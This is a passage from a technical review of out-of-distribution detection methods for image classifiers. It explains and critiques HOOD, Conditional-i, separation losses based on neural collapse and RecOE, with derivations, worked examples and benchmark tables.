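| WOODS | 7.80 | 6.74 |
| Medix | not reported | 5.42 |
| SAL | 1.88 | 1.40 |
| LoD | 1.63 | 1.05 |

Abbas and colleagues describe Medix as better than existing methods, but they leave SAL out of their results tables. At the same OOD share, SAL's average FPR95 is about a quarter of Medix's. Most of the gap comes from Places, where Medix has an FPR95 of 16.0% and SAL 1.3%. The five results behind Medix's reported average of 5.42% average 5.03%, which doesn't change the ranking. Medix also trailed WOODS in one test with the thousand-class ImageNet as the ID set and Textures as the outliers, at 7.5% against 5.4%.

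Ordinary outlier exposure works with a contaminated pool when the outliers look nothing like the ID images. At $\pi = 0.1$, its FPR95 was 1.6% on house numbers, but 27.9% on Textures and 60.2% on Places. SAL reduced FPR95 to 5.7% on Textures and 3.5% on Places.

The figure for Places is suspiciously good. Places contains forests, mountains and oceans, and CIFAR-100 has classes for forest, mountain and sea. A detector that recognised only unknown classes should accept some of these scenes as ID. A detector that rejects nearly all of them has probably learned to tell the two datasets apart, which is easy when the pool contains images from the test dataset. (The section on testing covers outliers from sources absent from the pool.)

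Geng and colleagues built harder tests in which the known and unknown classes come from the same dataset, so methods cannot separate them using differences between datasets. They ran the other methods themselves, using the published code. The table gives FPR95 in percent at $\pi = 0.1$. The average also includes two tests that combine CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, six known and four unknown classes | Tiny ImageNet | Average of four tests |
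|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 30.8 | 82.3 | 36.7 |
| WOODS | 32.3 | 74.6 | 37.9 |
| SAL | 13.0 | 48.4 | 19.2 |
| LoD | 2.6 | 47.6 | 13.4 |

The two filtering methods still outperform outlier exposure here, but WOODS no longer does. On Tiny ImageNet, even the better filtering method accepts almost half of the unknown images as in-distribution, although the unlabelled pool contained images of the unknown classes.

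The benefit of filtering also depends on the share of ID images in the pool. At $\pi = 0.9$, average FPR95 on these harder tests was 19.4% for SAL, 20.1% for outlier exposure, 16.3% for energy margins and 12.6% for LoD, so SAL's extra stage gained almost nothing. Energy margins are a sensible first choice for a pool that is mostly outliers if simplicity matters, although their accuracy on the known classes was lower than SAL's (89.6% against 91.4%). SAL or LoD is worth the additional training when the pool is mostly ID images.

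## Penalising dependence between ID and outlier features

The losses described so far set targets for the classifier's outputs and change its features only as a side effect. HOOD, the method of Lin and colleagues, directly penalises statistical dependence between the features of ID images and those of outliers.

### From covariance to independence

Covariance measures whether two numbers tend to rise and fall together:

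$$\text{Cov}(X,Y) = \mathbb{E}[XY] - \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$$

The covariance of $X$ and $Y$ is positive if large values of $X$ tend to come with large values of $Y$, and negative if they tend to come with small ones. A feature is a list of numbers, so the covariance between two features is a matrix with one entry for each pair of components. For two features with 640 components each, the matrix has 409,600 entries.

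Zero covariance does not imply independence. Suppose $X$ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and $Y = X^2$. Then $\mathbb{E}[XY]$ and $\mathbb{E}[X]$ are both zero, so the covariance is zero, yet $X$ determines $Y$. Covariance measures only linear dependence, and here $Y$ falls as $X$ goes from −1 to 0 and rises by the same amount as $X$ goes from 0 to 1, so the two trends cancel.

Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*, introduced a measure that also detects curved relations, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). It works with similarities instead of the raw numbers. A function called a kernel gives the similarity of two features, and Lin and colleagues use the Gaussian kernel:

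$$k(z,z') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z-z'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Identical features have a similarity of 1. With $\sigma = 5$, features at distance 5 have a similarity of 0.61 and features at distance 15 a similarity of 0.01. If $(z,g)$ and $(z',g')$ are two pairs drawn independently of each other, then

$$\text{HSIC} = \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')\,k(g,g')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]\,\mathbb{E}[k(g,g')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{z,g}\big[\mathbb{E}_{z'}k(z,z')\;\mathbb{E}_{g'}k(g,g')\big]$$

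With a Gaussian kernel, HSIC is zero only if $z$ and $g$ are independent. For $X$ and $X^2$, with similarity $e^{-(x-x')^2}$, HSIC is 0.398 + 0.360 − 0.710 = 0.048, so it detects their dependence even though their covariance is zero.

During training, the network sees only a batch of $N$ pairs. Let $K_z$ be the $N \times N$ table of similarities between the ID features and $K_g$ the same table for their partners. The matrix $H = I - \frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ centres a table by subtracting row and column averages. The batch estimate is

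$$\widehat{\text{HSIC}} = \frac{\text{tr}(K_z H K_g H)}{(N-1)^2}$$

The trace multiplies the centred similarity of each pair of ID images by that of their partners and sums the products. The estimate is therefore large when similar ID images have similar partners.

For example, suppose two cars and two trucks are paired with two dogs and two chairs, and similarity is 1 within a kind and 0 between kinds. Centring turns these values into 0.5 and −0.5. If both cars are paired with dogs and both trucks with chairs, all 16 products are 0.25, and the estimate is 4/9, or about 0.44. If each kind of vehicle is paired with one dog and one chair, the products sum to zero, so the estimate is zero.

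The link to covariance appears if the kernel is simply the inner product, $k(z,z') = z^\top z'$, which is called the linear kernel. Let $Z$ and $G$ hold the features of the batch as rows, so that $K_z = ZZ^\top$ and $K_g = GG^\top$. Moving the first factor of the trace to the end leaves the trace unchanged, which gives

$$\frac{\text{tr}(ZZ^\top H GG^\top H)}{(N-1)^2} = \frac{\text{tr}(Z^\top HG\,G^\top HZ)}{(N-1)^2} = \lVert C\rVert_F^2, \qquad C = \frac{Z^\top HG}{N-1}$$

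$C$ is the sample cross-covariance matrix, and $\lVert C\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of its squared entries. HSIC with a linear kernel therefore penalises only covariance and would not detect the relation between $X$ and $X^2$.

### How HOOD trains and scores

One training step of HOOD goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled ID images and a batch of outliers, and pair them up. On CIFAR-100, Lin and colleagues used 128 ID images and 256 outliers.
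2. Compute the features of all the images.
3. Compute the HSIC estimate between the ID images and the first half of the outliers, do the same with the second half, and average the two.
4. Update the network to reduce $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\,\widehat{\text{HSIC}}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy on the ID images.

The experiments use $\lambda = 1$ and $\sigma = 5$ for CIFAR-100, and $\lambda = 3$ and $\sigma = 8$ for Places365, a dataset of scene images. Unlike outlier exposure, this loss sets no target for the class probabilities of an outlier.

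A single test image has no partner, so HOOD needs a separate detection score. It takes the largest absolute inner product between the image's feature $q$ and any class mean:

$$S(q) = \max_c \lvert \mu_c^\top q \rvert$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average feature of the training images in class $c$. Suppose the mean for cars is (3, 1) and the mean for trucks is (1, 4). A dog with feature (0.5, 0.5) has inner products of 2 and 2.5, so its score is 2.5. A truck with feature (1, 3) has 6 and 13, so its score is 13.

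Lin and colleagues derive this score from the linear-kernel formula by filling the outlier half of the batch with copies of the test image. Centring would turn these identical rows into zeros, which is correct because a constant is independent of everything, but their derivation omits centring. The resulting score measures how strongly an image resembles a class mean, and is close to an ordinary logit with the class mean as the weights.

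### Conditional-i: one penalty per class

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Conditional Kernel Independence Model*, compute the penalty for each class separately and average the results:

$$R = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{\text{tr}(K_z^{(c)} H K_g H)}{(N-1)^2}$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes and $K_z^{(c)}$ contains only images of class $c$. The stated reason for handling each class separately is that dependence can cancel between classes. If a component of the outlier feature rises with the ID feature for cars and falls with it for trucks, the covariance over all vehicles may be zero.

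An ordinary batch has too few images of each class for this: a batch of 256 CIFAR-100 images has fewer than three per class on average. The method, called Conditional-i, therefore keeps a queue of recent features for each class and pairs them with the outliers in the current batch. New features replace the oldest, and a queue of 256 takes about 100 batches to refill. Each step uses a random sample of the classes to save time.

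The test score is again the strongest match with any class, but the matrices in the printed formula have incompatible sizes. The match with a class is probably meant to be the root mean square of the inner products between the test feature and the features of that class. Multiplying the matrices in the other order would give a score that depends only on the length of the test feature, not its direction.

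### Random pairs are already independent

The rationale for both methods has a gap. If the ID images and outliers are drawn independently, knowing that an ID image shows a truck gives no information about the outlier paired with it. Running each image through the network cannot change this, so their features are independent for any network, even an untrained one, and the true HSIC is zero before training starts.

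Both methods pair ID and outlier features at random. Lin and colleagues sample from the two training sets without a rule for matching images. Wang, Zou and colleagues shuffle the outlier pool, then pair the features in each queue with whatever outliers are in the current batch. Lin and colleagues illustrate dependence with $z = 10000 - 3g$, where each ID feature can be calculated from the outlier feature paired with it, but random pairing does not produce relations like this.

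Even when ID and outlier features are independent, the batch estimate is positive on average. In the example with four vehicles, random pairing puts both cars with the same kind of outlier one time in three, so the estimate averages 0.44/3, or 0.148.

The general value follows from the published loss. Assume that $k(z,z) = 1$, as for the Gaussian kernel, and let $m_z$ be the mean similarity of two different ID images and $m_g$ that of two different outliers. The expected similarity table has ones on the diagonal and $m_z$ everywhere else:

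$$\mathbb{E}[K_z] = (1-m_z)I + m_z\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

Centring removes the second term, because $H\mathbf{1} = 0$, and leaves $(1-m_z)H$. The same holds for the outliers. Since the two tables are independent, the expectation of their product is the product of their expectations:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{tr}(K_zHK_gH)\big] = (1-m_z)(1-m_g)\,\text{tr}(H) = (1-m_z)(1-m_g)(N-1)$$

Dividing by $(N-1)^2$ gives

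$$\mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{\text{HSIC}}\big] = \frac{(1-m_z)(1-m_g)}{N-1}$$

In the four-vehicle example both mean similarities are 1/3, and the formula gives (2/3)(2/3)/3 = 0.148, as before.

Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues (2007) derived this bias in *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence* for an estimator that divides by $N^2$. Their value for independent variables is $(1-\lVert\mu_x\rVert^2)(1-\lVert\mu_y\rVert^2)/N$, where the squared norms are the mean similarities $m_z$ and $m_g$. At $N = 128$, it differs from the formula above by less than 1%. The bias does little harm in their setting because the data are fixed and the test's threshold allows for it, whereas a network in training can change the similarities and therefore the bias.

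With $N = 128$ and $m_z = 0.1$, raising $m_g$ from 0.5 to 0.95 cuts the expected penalty from 0.0035 to 0.00035, even though the features are independent in both cases. Bunching the outlier features together therefore lowers the penalty. Bunching the ID features does too, but cross-entropy counteracts this by keeping the classes apart. No other part of the loss acts directly on the outliers. The same problem occurs with a linear kernel, where the expected penalty is the total variance of the ID features times that of the outlier features, divided by $N-1$.

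The penalty never compares an ID feature with an outlier feature, because $K_z$ contains only ID images and $K_g$ only outliers. In principle, the outlier features could cluster among the truck features. HOOD still detects outliers, possibly because their features gather near the origin, where features are close together and have small inner products with every class mean. Measuring the length of the outlier features would test this guess.

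Lin and colleagues support their account with a plot in which HOOD reaches a lower HSIC during training than other methods, but bunching would produce the same plot. Their comparison of kernels is more informative. With strong augmentation of the outliers, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 34.4% with the Gaussian kernel and 34.7% with the linear one. If removing nonlinear dependence were important, the linear kernel should have done noticeably worse.

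They also compared HOOD with a penalty based on the distance between the two feature distributions, which had an FPR95 of 61.4% on CIFAR-100. They conclude that independence is a better aim than separation. But they say in one place that this penalty minimises the distance, which would draw the distributions together, and in another that it separates them, so it is unclear what the baseline did.

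At $N = 128$, the expected penalty is at most 1/127, or about 0.008, whereas the cross-entropy of an untrained classifier with 100 classes is about 4.6. The penalty can still shape the outlier features if little else affects them.

### Batch normalisation and the class-conditional case

Shared batch normalisation breaks strict independence between ID and outlier features. It rescales the values inside the network by their mean and variance over the batch, so if ID images and outliers go through together, an unusual set of outliers slightly changes the ID features. Lin and colleagues' pseudocode passes the two groups through separately, which would avoid this.

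The derivation still holds almost unchanged when ID and outlier images share a forward pass, because batch normalisation doesn't depend on which outlier is paired with which ID image. For any given batch, the average of the estimate over all possible pairings is exactly $(1-m_z)(1-m_g)/(N-1)$, where $m_z$ and $m_g$ are the mean similarities in that batch. However, the shared statistics can make these two means vary together from batch to batch.

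For Conditional-i, the expected penalty for class $c$ has the same form, with $m_z$ replaced by the mean similarity within that class. Images of one class usually have similar features, so the pressure on the outliers is weaker. At a within-class similarity of 0.8, it is 0.2/0.9 of the pressure in the example above, or less than a quarter. Any pressure on the ID features now pulls together images of the same class, which helps classification. This could give Conditional-i an advantage over HOOD even if there were no dependence to remove.

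When Wang, Zou and colleagues reduced the batch size from 256 to 16, AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell from 90.0% to 87.4%, which they attributed to the estimator's larger bias at small batch sizes. By the formula, the smaller batch also makes the whole penalty 255/15 = 17 times as strong at equal similarities. Retuning $\lambda$ for each batch size would show how much of the drop comes from the stronger penalty.

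They also offer a theorem in support of the method. It treats each outlier as the product of hidden variables $\beta$ and bounds their influence on the features of ID images:

$$\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial z^{(c)}_i}{\partial \beta_j}\right| \le K\,C_d^{1/3}\,\epsilon^{1/3}$$

$K$ is a constant, $C_d$ limits the third derivatives of the functions involved, and $\epsilon$ shrinks towards a fixed floor as the number of samples grows. The network computes $z^{(c)}$ from the ID image alone. Apart from the effect of batch normalisation, the derivative on the left is therefore exactly zero with or without the penalty, so the bound holds but gives no reason to use the method.

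Two experiments could settle how these penalties work. The first would switch to the unbiased estimator that Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues also give, whose expected value is zero for independent variables. With separate normalisation, training on it would not push the features in any direction on average, so if the gain remained, that would be evidence against the bunching explanation. The second would replace HSIC with a direct penalty on the spread of the outlier features, $1 - m_g$. If bunching causes the gain, this should work about as well as HOOD.

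### Results on CIFAR-100 and Places365

Lin and colleagues trained every method from scratch for 100 passes, with twice as many outliers as ID images. They took outliers from Tiny Images for CIFAR-100, and from ImageNet-21K minus the standard thousand classes for Places365. The table gives FPR95 in percent, averaged over five test sets for CIFAR-100 and four for Places365. Lin and colleagues take their metrics from Hendrycks and colleagues, so FPR95 probably follows the reversed convention.

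| Method | CIFAR-100 | Places365 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 47.61 | 78.91 |
| Outlier exposure, strong augmentation | 58.24 | 77.73 |
| Energy margins | 43.53 | 58.27 |
| HOOD | 43.81 | 53.85 |
| HOOD, strong augmentation | 34.44 | 48.29 |

Strong augmentation applies four random distortions to each outlier, while ID images get only the usual crops and flips. On CIFAR-100, HOOD without strong augmentation matches energy margins, and it outperforms them only when the augmentation is added. On Places365, HOOD leads energy margins by 4.4 points without strong augmentation, and the augmentation adds another 5.6.

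HOOD also has its own detection score, which changes the comparison with outlier exposure. Lin and colleagues tried that score on other classifiers for CIFAR-100:

| Training | Top probability | Class-mean score |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 65.84 | 80.03 |
| Outlier exposure | 47.61 | 40.72 |
| HOOD | not reported | 43.81 |
| Outlier exposure, strong augmentation | 58.24 | not reported |
| HOOD, strong augmentation | 45.05 | 34.44 |

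With the same score and the same mild augmentation, outlier exposure beats HOOD by three points, so the penalty by itself does not improve results here. Augmentation alone is not enough either, since it makes outlier exposure ten points worse when the top probability is the score. The best result needs the penalty, the augmentation and the new score together. The missing entry for augmented outlier exposure would show how much the penalty contributes.

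It is unclear why augmentation helps one method and harms the other. Outlier exposure may learn to recognise the distortions, which ordinary test images lack. But HOOD could do the same, so this doesn't explain why augmentation helps HOOD.

The averages also hide HOOD's poor results on near OOD images. With CIFAR-10 images as the OOD set for the CIFAR-100 classifier, FPR95 was 53.8% for outlier exposure, 70.6% for HOOD and 78.7% for HOOD with augmentation. On house numbers, the rates were 38.0%, 23.6% and 7.0%. The pattern was the same for Places365, where augmentation raised HOOD's FPR95 from 88.9% to 91.2% on 69 scene categories held out of training but lowered it from 46.9% to 31.0% on surface textures. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that HOOD can do worse when the OOD images are close to the ID images. Bunching would explain this, because gathering the training outliers in one place does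 little to separate an unfamiliar animal from the known ones.

HOOD needs few outliers, as its performance on CIFAR-100 fell noticeably only when the pool had fewer than 10,000 images. The kind of outlier mattered more than the number. When Lin and colleagues sorted the pool into eight groups by an ordinary classifier's confidence, from highest to lowest, HOOD did best with the fifth and sixth groups.

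Wang, Zou and colleagues later used a larger network and shuffled the outlier pool, and most of the differences between methods on CIFAR-100 disappeared. Earlier experiments had read Tiny Images in blocks, and neighbouring images in that dataset tend to show the same kind of thing. The table gives FPR95 in percent. For the thousand-class ImageNet, the outlier pool is ImageNet-21K.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
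|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 33.41 | 57.32 |
| Energy margins | 33.07 | 48.90 |
| HOOD | 33.20 | 46.30 |
| HOOD with memory queues | 32.97 | 48.42 |
| Conditional-i | 32.66 | 42.84 |

On CIFAR-100 the five methods are within a point of each other, and outlier exposure alone varied by about a point between runs. Shuffling and the larger network were introduced together, so their effects cannot be separated, but combined they helped outlier exposure far more than the independence penalty had. Both papers report an FPR95 of 65.84% for a classifier trained without outliers, although their networks differ, so one may have reused the other's figure.

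Conditional-i does better on ImageNet, where it beats energy margins by six points. The row for HOOD with memory queues fills them with random classes, so the queues do not explain the advantage. The advantage depends heavily on the detection score. With the top probability as the score, Conditional-i's FPR95 was 56.8%, barely below the 57.3% of outlier exposure. The new score raised an ordinary classifier's FPR95 from 66.1% to 70.7%, so it seems to work only with features trained for it.

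After Tiny Images was withdrawn, Wang, Zou and colleagues promised new CIFAR-100 results using the 300K random images. As of February 2026, their code page still listed the results as coming soon.

### Near-zero errors on Tiny-ImageNet

Lin and colleagues' third ID set was Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 ImageNet classes at 64 × 64 pixels. FPR95 averaged 0.01% for HOOD and 0.00% for energy margins, compared with 62.8% for a classifier trained without outliers. Outlier exposure averaged 7.8%, but its FPR95 was 0.00% on photographs of the other 800 classes of the standard ImageNet. Perfect separation by class is hard to believe here, because these photographs come from the same collection as the known classes and include many similar animals and objects.

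Resizing is a likely explanation. Tiny ImageNet comes shrunk to 64 pixels, but the ImageNet-21K outliers and the photographs of the other 800 classes are larger and had to be shrunk for the experiment. If the two procedures leave different traces, such as slightly sharper edges, a network can learn the trace from the training outliers and detect it in the test images.

The other two ID sets fit this explanation. CIFAR-100 comes from the same collection of shrunken images as its outliers, and the Places365 images and their outliers were all large photographs. Neither setting offers the same shortcut or produced errors near zero. HOOD also reached 1.7% on Tiny ImageNet when its only training outliers were distorted copies of the ID images, which contain no new classes. Distortions such as rotation recompute the pixels much as resizing does, so they may leave similar traces.

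Nobody appears to have tested this explanation for the Tiny ImageNet result, but resizing has produced misleading results in similar experiments. *CSI* (2020) reports that the resized scene and ImageNet images in common CIFAR tests contained artificial noise, and that a simple measure of pixel variation could detect these images. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) varied only the method of shrinking the scene images, and existing detectors had unusually low error rates with the crudest method, which copies the nearest pixel.

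*Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024) reports a similar problem with a single model built on ImageNet images at 64 × 64 pixels. Images from other datasets had to be resized to fit the model, and mismatched resizing made the results too optimistic, because enlarging small images blurs them and shrinking large ones does not. The fix was to shrink the larger images to the size of the smaller ones and then enlarge both in the same way. A smoother shrinking method may not be enough. Yang and colleagues replaced nearest-pixel copying with bilinear interpolation, which averages neighbouring pixels, but *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) reports that linear interpolation still left artefacts that made OOD images easy to detect.

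A simple check would be to shrink full-size ImageNet photographs of the 200 known classes with the code used for the outliers. A detector that relies on class should accept them. If it rejects them, the near-zero errors came from resizing.

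## Giving ID and outlier images separate feature subspaces

HOOD's independence penalty allows ID and outlier features to point in the same direction. Two later methods prevent this by training the network to use different directions of feature space for ID images and outliers.

### Projection and reconstruction error

A subspace is a flat part of feature space that passes through the origin, such as a line or a plane. The projection of a feature onto a line is the closest point to it on the line. For example, the unit vector $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ gives the direction of a line in two-dimensional feature space. The inner product of the feature $z = (2, 1)$ with $u$ is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so its projection onto the line is $2u = (1.2, 1.6)$. The remainder is (0.8, −0.6), and its squared length, 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, is the reconstruction error. The squared length of $z$ is 5, so the projection accounts for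 four fifths of it.

For a subspace with $k$ dimensions, the columns of a matrix $U$ hold $k$ perpendicular vectors of length 1, called an orthonormal basis. The projection is $UU^\top z$, and the error is

$$e(z; U) = \lVert z - UU^\top z\rVert^2$$

Two subspaces are orthogonal if every vector in one is at right angles to every vector in the other. A feature that lies in one subspace projects to zero on the other, so its projection error there equals its squared length.

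### Neural collapse

Training usually continues long after a network classifies all its training images correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured how the features change in this phase in three types of network on seven datasets. The features of each class moved closer to their class mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, moved towards equal lengths and equal angles between each pair, and the classifier's weights lined up with them. The researchers called this neural collapse.

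With three classes, such as cars, trucks and motorcycles, fully collapsed class means form an equilateral triangle, for example with corners at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The cosine of the angle between any two means is −1/2, and with $C$ classes it is $-1/(C-1)$. The triangle spans only two dimensions, and the means of $C$ classes span only $C-1$. ResNet-18 features have 512 dimensions, so ten collapsed classes would leave about 500 of them nearly unused.

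*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 showed less complete collapse on test images than on training images. A detector has to accept these test images as in-distribution.

Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023) found in *NECO* that, even without outliers in training, the average OOD feature moves towards a right angle with every ID class mean. The features of individual OOD images need not do the same. For example, outlier features at (2, 1) and (−2, 1) average to (0, 1), which is orthogonal to a class mean at (1, 0), but each points mostly along the class mean's axis.

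### Pushing outliers off the classifier's weights

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train the network to move outliers into the unused dimensions. Their separation loss for an outlier is

$$L_{\text{Sep}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\lvert z^\top w_i\rvert$$

where $z$ is the outlier's feature and $w_i$ is the weight vector of class $i$, both scaled to length 1. Each term is the absolute cosine of the angle between the two.

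With two collapsed classes, the weight vectors point in opposite directions, say (1, 0, 0) for cars and (−1, 0, 0) for trucks. A dog image with feature vector (1, 2, 2) has length 3, so its cosines with the two weight vectors are 1/3 and −1/3, and its separation loss is 1/3. Moving the feature vector to (0, 2, 2) lowers the loss to zero and makes the two logits equal, apart from any bias terms in the last layer. The separation loss therefore pushes the outputs in the same direction as the uniform-target loss.

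A clustering loss, $L_{\text{Clu}} = -z_{\text{ID}}^\top w_y$, draws each ID feature towards the weight of its correct class. The full objective is

$$L_{\text{CE}} + L_{\text{Clu}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{OE}} + L_{\text{Sep}}$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy on ID images and $L_{\text{OE}}$ is the uniform-target loss on outliers. On CIFAR, Wu and colleagues add the two new losses only for the last 25 of 50 fine-tuning passes, to give the ID features time to collapse.

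The detection score is the top softmax probability plus the average absolute cosine. Under full collapse, an ID feature has a cosine of 1 with its own class and $-1/(C-1)$ with each of the others, so the average is $2/C$. This is 0.2 with ten classes and 0.02 with 100, so the cosine term should matter little when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, dropping it raised FPR95 from 29.5% to 30.0%.

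### Results of the separation loss

Wu and colleagues used a WideResNet-40-2 for CIFAR, with the 300K random images as outliers, and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, with images from ImageNet-21K. The table gives FPR95 in percent, averaged over five test sets for CIFAR and four for ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 3.4 | 37.8 | 59.7 |
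| DAL | 2.7 | 31.5 | 59.4 |
| Separation and clustering losses | 2.5 | 29.5 | 56.7 |

Accuracy on the known ImageNet classes stayed at about 76% for all three methods. On CIFAR-100, Wu and colleagues' method reliably beats outlier exposure, but its lead over DAL is less certain. Over five runs, it averaged 29.5% (lower is better) and DAL averaged 30.4%, a gap smaller than DAL's standard deviation of about 1.5 points. On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, DAL was slightly ahead, at 56.7% against 56.9%.

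Most of the improvement comes from the separation loss. On CIFAR-100, adding it to outlier exposure cut FPR95 from 37.8% to 33.3%. Adding the clustering loss instead raised FPR95 to 39.9%, but adding both losses cut it to 29.5%. Tighter ID clusters therefore seem to help only once something moves the outliers away. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) similarly reports that a loss that compacts the ID clusters harmed OOD detection.

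Wu and colleagues also tried pushing outliers away from the weights by distance instead of angle. This gave 43.2% on CIFAR-100, worse than ordinary outlier exposure, so direction seems to matter. Spare dimensions may matter less than the theory suggests. In a narrower network with 64 feature components and 100 classes, the weights can span the whole feature space, but the method lowered FPR95 from 46.4% to 44.3%.

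On near-OOD images the gain was small. With CIFAR-100 images as the OOD set for a CIFAR-10 classifier, FPR95 was 24.6%, compared with 25.1% for outlier exposure.

### How separate do the features become?

Wu and colleagues measured the separation on OOD images unseen in training. The average cosine between an image's features and the weight of its predicted class fell from 0.32 under outlier exposure to almost zero. The error in reconstructing the features from the subspace that the weights span is a more direct measure. The gap in this error between OOD and ID images was 0.43, compared with 0.42 for outlier exposure. The ID images had an error of 0.43, so a good part of their features also lies outside the subspace. *CORE* (2026) found that this part carries class information, more so in transformers than in convolutional networks.

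In *GEODE*, Abrahao (2026) reimplemented the method on a ResNet-18 with different outliers and found a stronger separation. OOD features had only 7.3% of their squared length in the classifier's subspace, compared with 60.7% for ID features. This hardly improved detection from the classifier's outputs. Using the top probability to detect near-OOD images gave an AUROC of 93.8% on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 94.9% and 87.1% for outlier exposure.

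This is less surprising than it looks, because the logits don't depend on the unused dimensions. In the car-and-truck example, the features (1, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 2) have the same logits. *FEVER OOD* (2025) identifies this as a weakness of energy scores. Moving outlier features into the unused dimensions therefore helps such scores only by shrinking the features' component in the used dimensions, which ordinary outlier exposure already does to some extent.

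A score that uses the features directly should benefit more, but Abrahao found the opposite. Distance to the nearest training features gave an AUROC of 14.4% on CIFAR-10, far below chance, compared with 88.9% for outlier exposure. Abrahao explains this with a theorem that if ID and OOD features are perfectly orthogonal, every OOD feature is the same distance from every ID feature, whatever the class. I don't think the theorem explains the result. For features of length 1, that distance is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, and an ID test image should be much closer than that to training images of its own class, so the score should work well. The real features are not perfectly orthogonal, and outliers may be close to ID features in the directions outside the classifier's subspace, but nobody seems to have checked whether they are.

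### RecOE: a learned basis for each kind of image

Wu and colleagues take the ID subspace from the classifier's weights and do not describe the outliers at all. RecOE, the method that Shen, Fang and colleagues propose in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, learns one basis for ID features, $U_{\text{in}}$, and another for outlier features, $U_{\text{aux}}$. Training starts from an ordinary classifier and works as follows:

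1. Scale every feature to length 1. Before using a basis, subtract the mean feature of the images it describes, ID or outlier. Testing uses running averages of these means.
2. Compute each image's reconstruction errors, $E_{\text{in}}$ and $E_{\text{aux}}$, from the two bases.
3. Add up the errors from the matching basis, which gives the fitting loss:
$$L_{\text{fit}} = \sum_{\text{ID}} E_{\text{in}} + \sum_{\text{out}} E_{\text{aux}}$$
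4. Penalise any error from the wrong basis that is below a margin $m$:
$$L_{\text{sep}} = \sum_{\text{ID}} \max(0,\, m - E_{\text{aux}}) + \sum_{\text{out}} \max(0,\, m - E_{\text{in}})$$
5. Penalise overlap between the bases with $L_{\text{ortho}} = \lVert U_{\text{in}}^\top U_{\text{aux}}\rVert_F^2$, the sum of the squared inner products between their columns.
6. Update the network and both bases to reduce $L_{\text{CE}} + \gamma\,(L_{\text{fit}} + L_{\text{sep}} + \beta L_{\text{ortho}})$, keeping the columns of each basis perpendicular and of length 1.

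The experiments use $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.001$. There is no uniform-target loss.

The bases start at half their final size and grow during training. For CIFAR-10, they go from 32 columns to 48, 56, 60, 62, 63 and 64, expanding every 500 updates. Each expansion keeps the existing directions and adds random ones perpendicular to them. This gradual growth is meant to fit the main directions of variation before the minor ones.

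The detection score is

$$S = E_{\text{aux}} - E_{\text{in}}$$

so an image scores high if the ID basis describes it better. Suppose features have three components, $U_{\text{in}}$ is the first axis and $U_{\text{aux}}$ the second. For simplicity, let both bases share the same mean, already subtracted here.

| Image | Feature | $E_{\text{in}}$ | $E_{\text{aux}}$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05 | 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 | 0.77 |
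| Dog | (0.3, 0.8, 0.1) | 0.64 + 0.01 = 0.65 | 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10 | −0.55 |

The two images' wrong-basis errors, 0.82 and 0.65, both exceed the CIFAR-10 margin of 0.5, so neither image adds to the margin loss. On ImageNet the margin is 5, which no image can reach. A feature of length 1 minus a mean of such features has a length of at most 2, so its error is at most 4. The ImageNet loss therefore always rewards a larger wrong-basis error.

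### Results of RecOE

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a WideResNet-40-2 on CIFAR-10 with outliers from Tiny ImageNet, and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with outliers from ImageNet-21K. Their baselines include VPC and Mahalanobis++. VPC, from *Let OOD Feature Exploring Vast Predefined Classifiers*, fixes orthogonal spaces for ID and outlier images in advance. Mahalanobis++ measures distances in feature space and needs no outliers. The table gives average FPR95 and accuracy on the known classes, both in percent.

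| Method | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet FPR95 | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ | 19.6 | 94.8 | 49.5 | 68.7 |
| Outlier exposure | 13.8 | 94.5 | 61.9 | 75.9 |
| Wu and colleagues | 9.0 | 94.4 | 60.2 | 76.4 |
| VPC | 15.1 | 94.1 | 56.5 | 76.1 |
| RecOE | 4.4 | 94.7 | 36.3 | 75.7 |

These are large gains with little loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, they come from two of the five test sets. The error rate fell from 44.9% under outlier exposure to 8.3% on scenes from Places365, and from 21.8% to 11.3% on Textures. Outlier exposure already had error rates of 1% or less on the other three.

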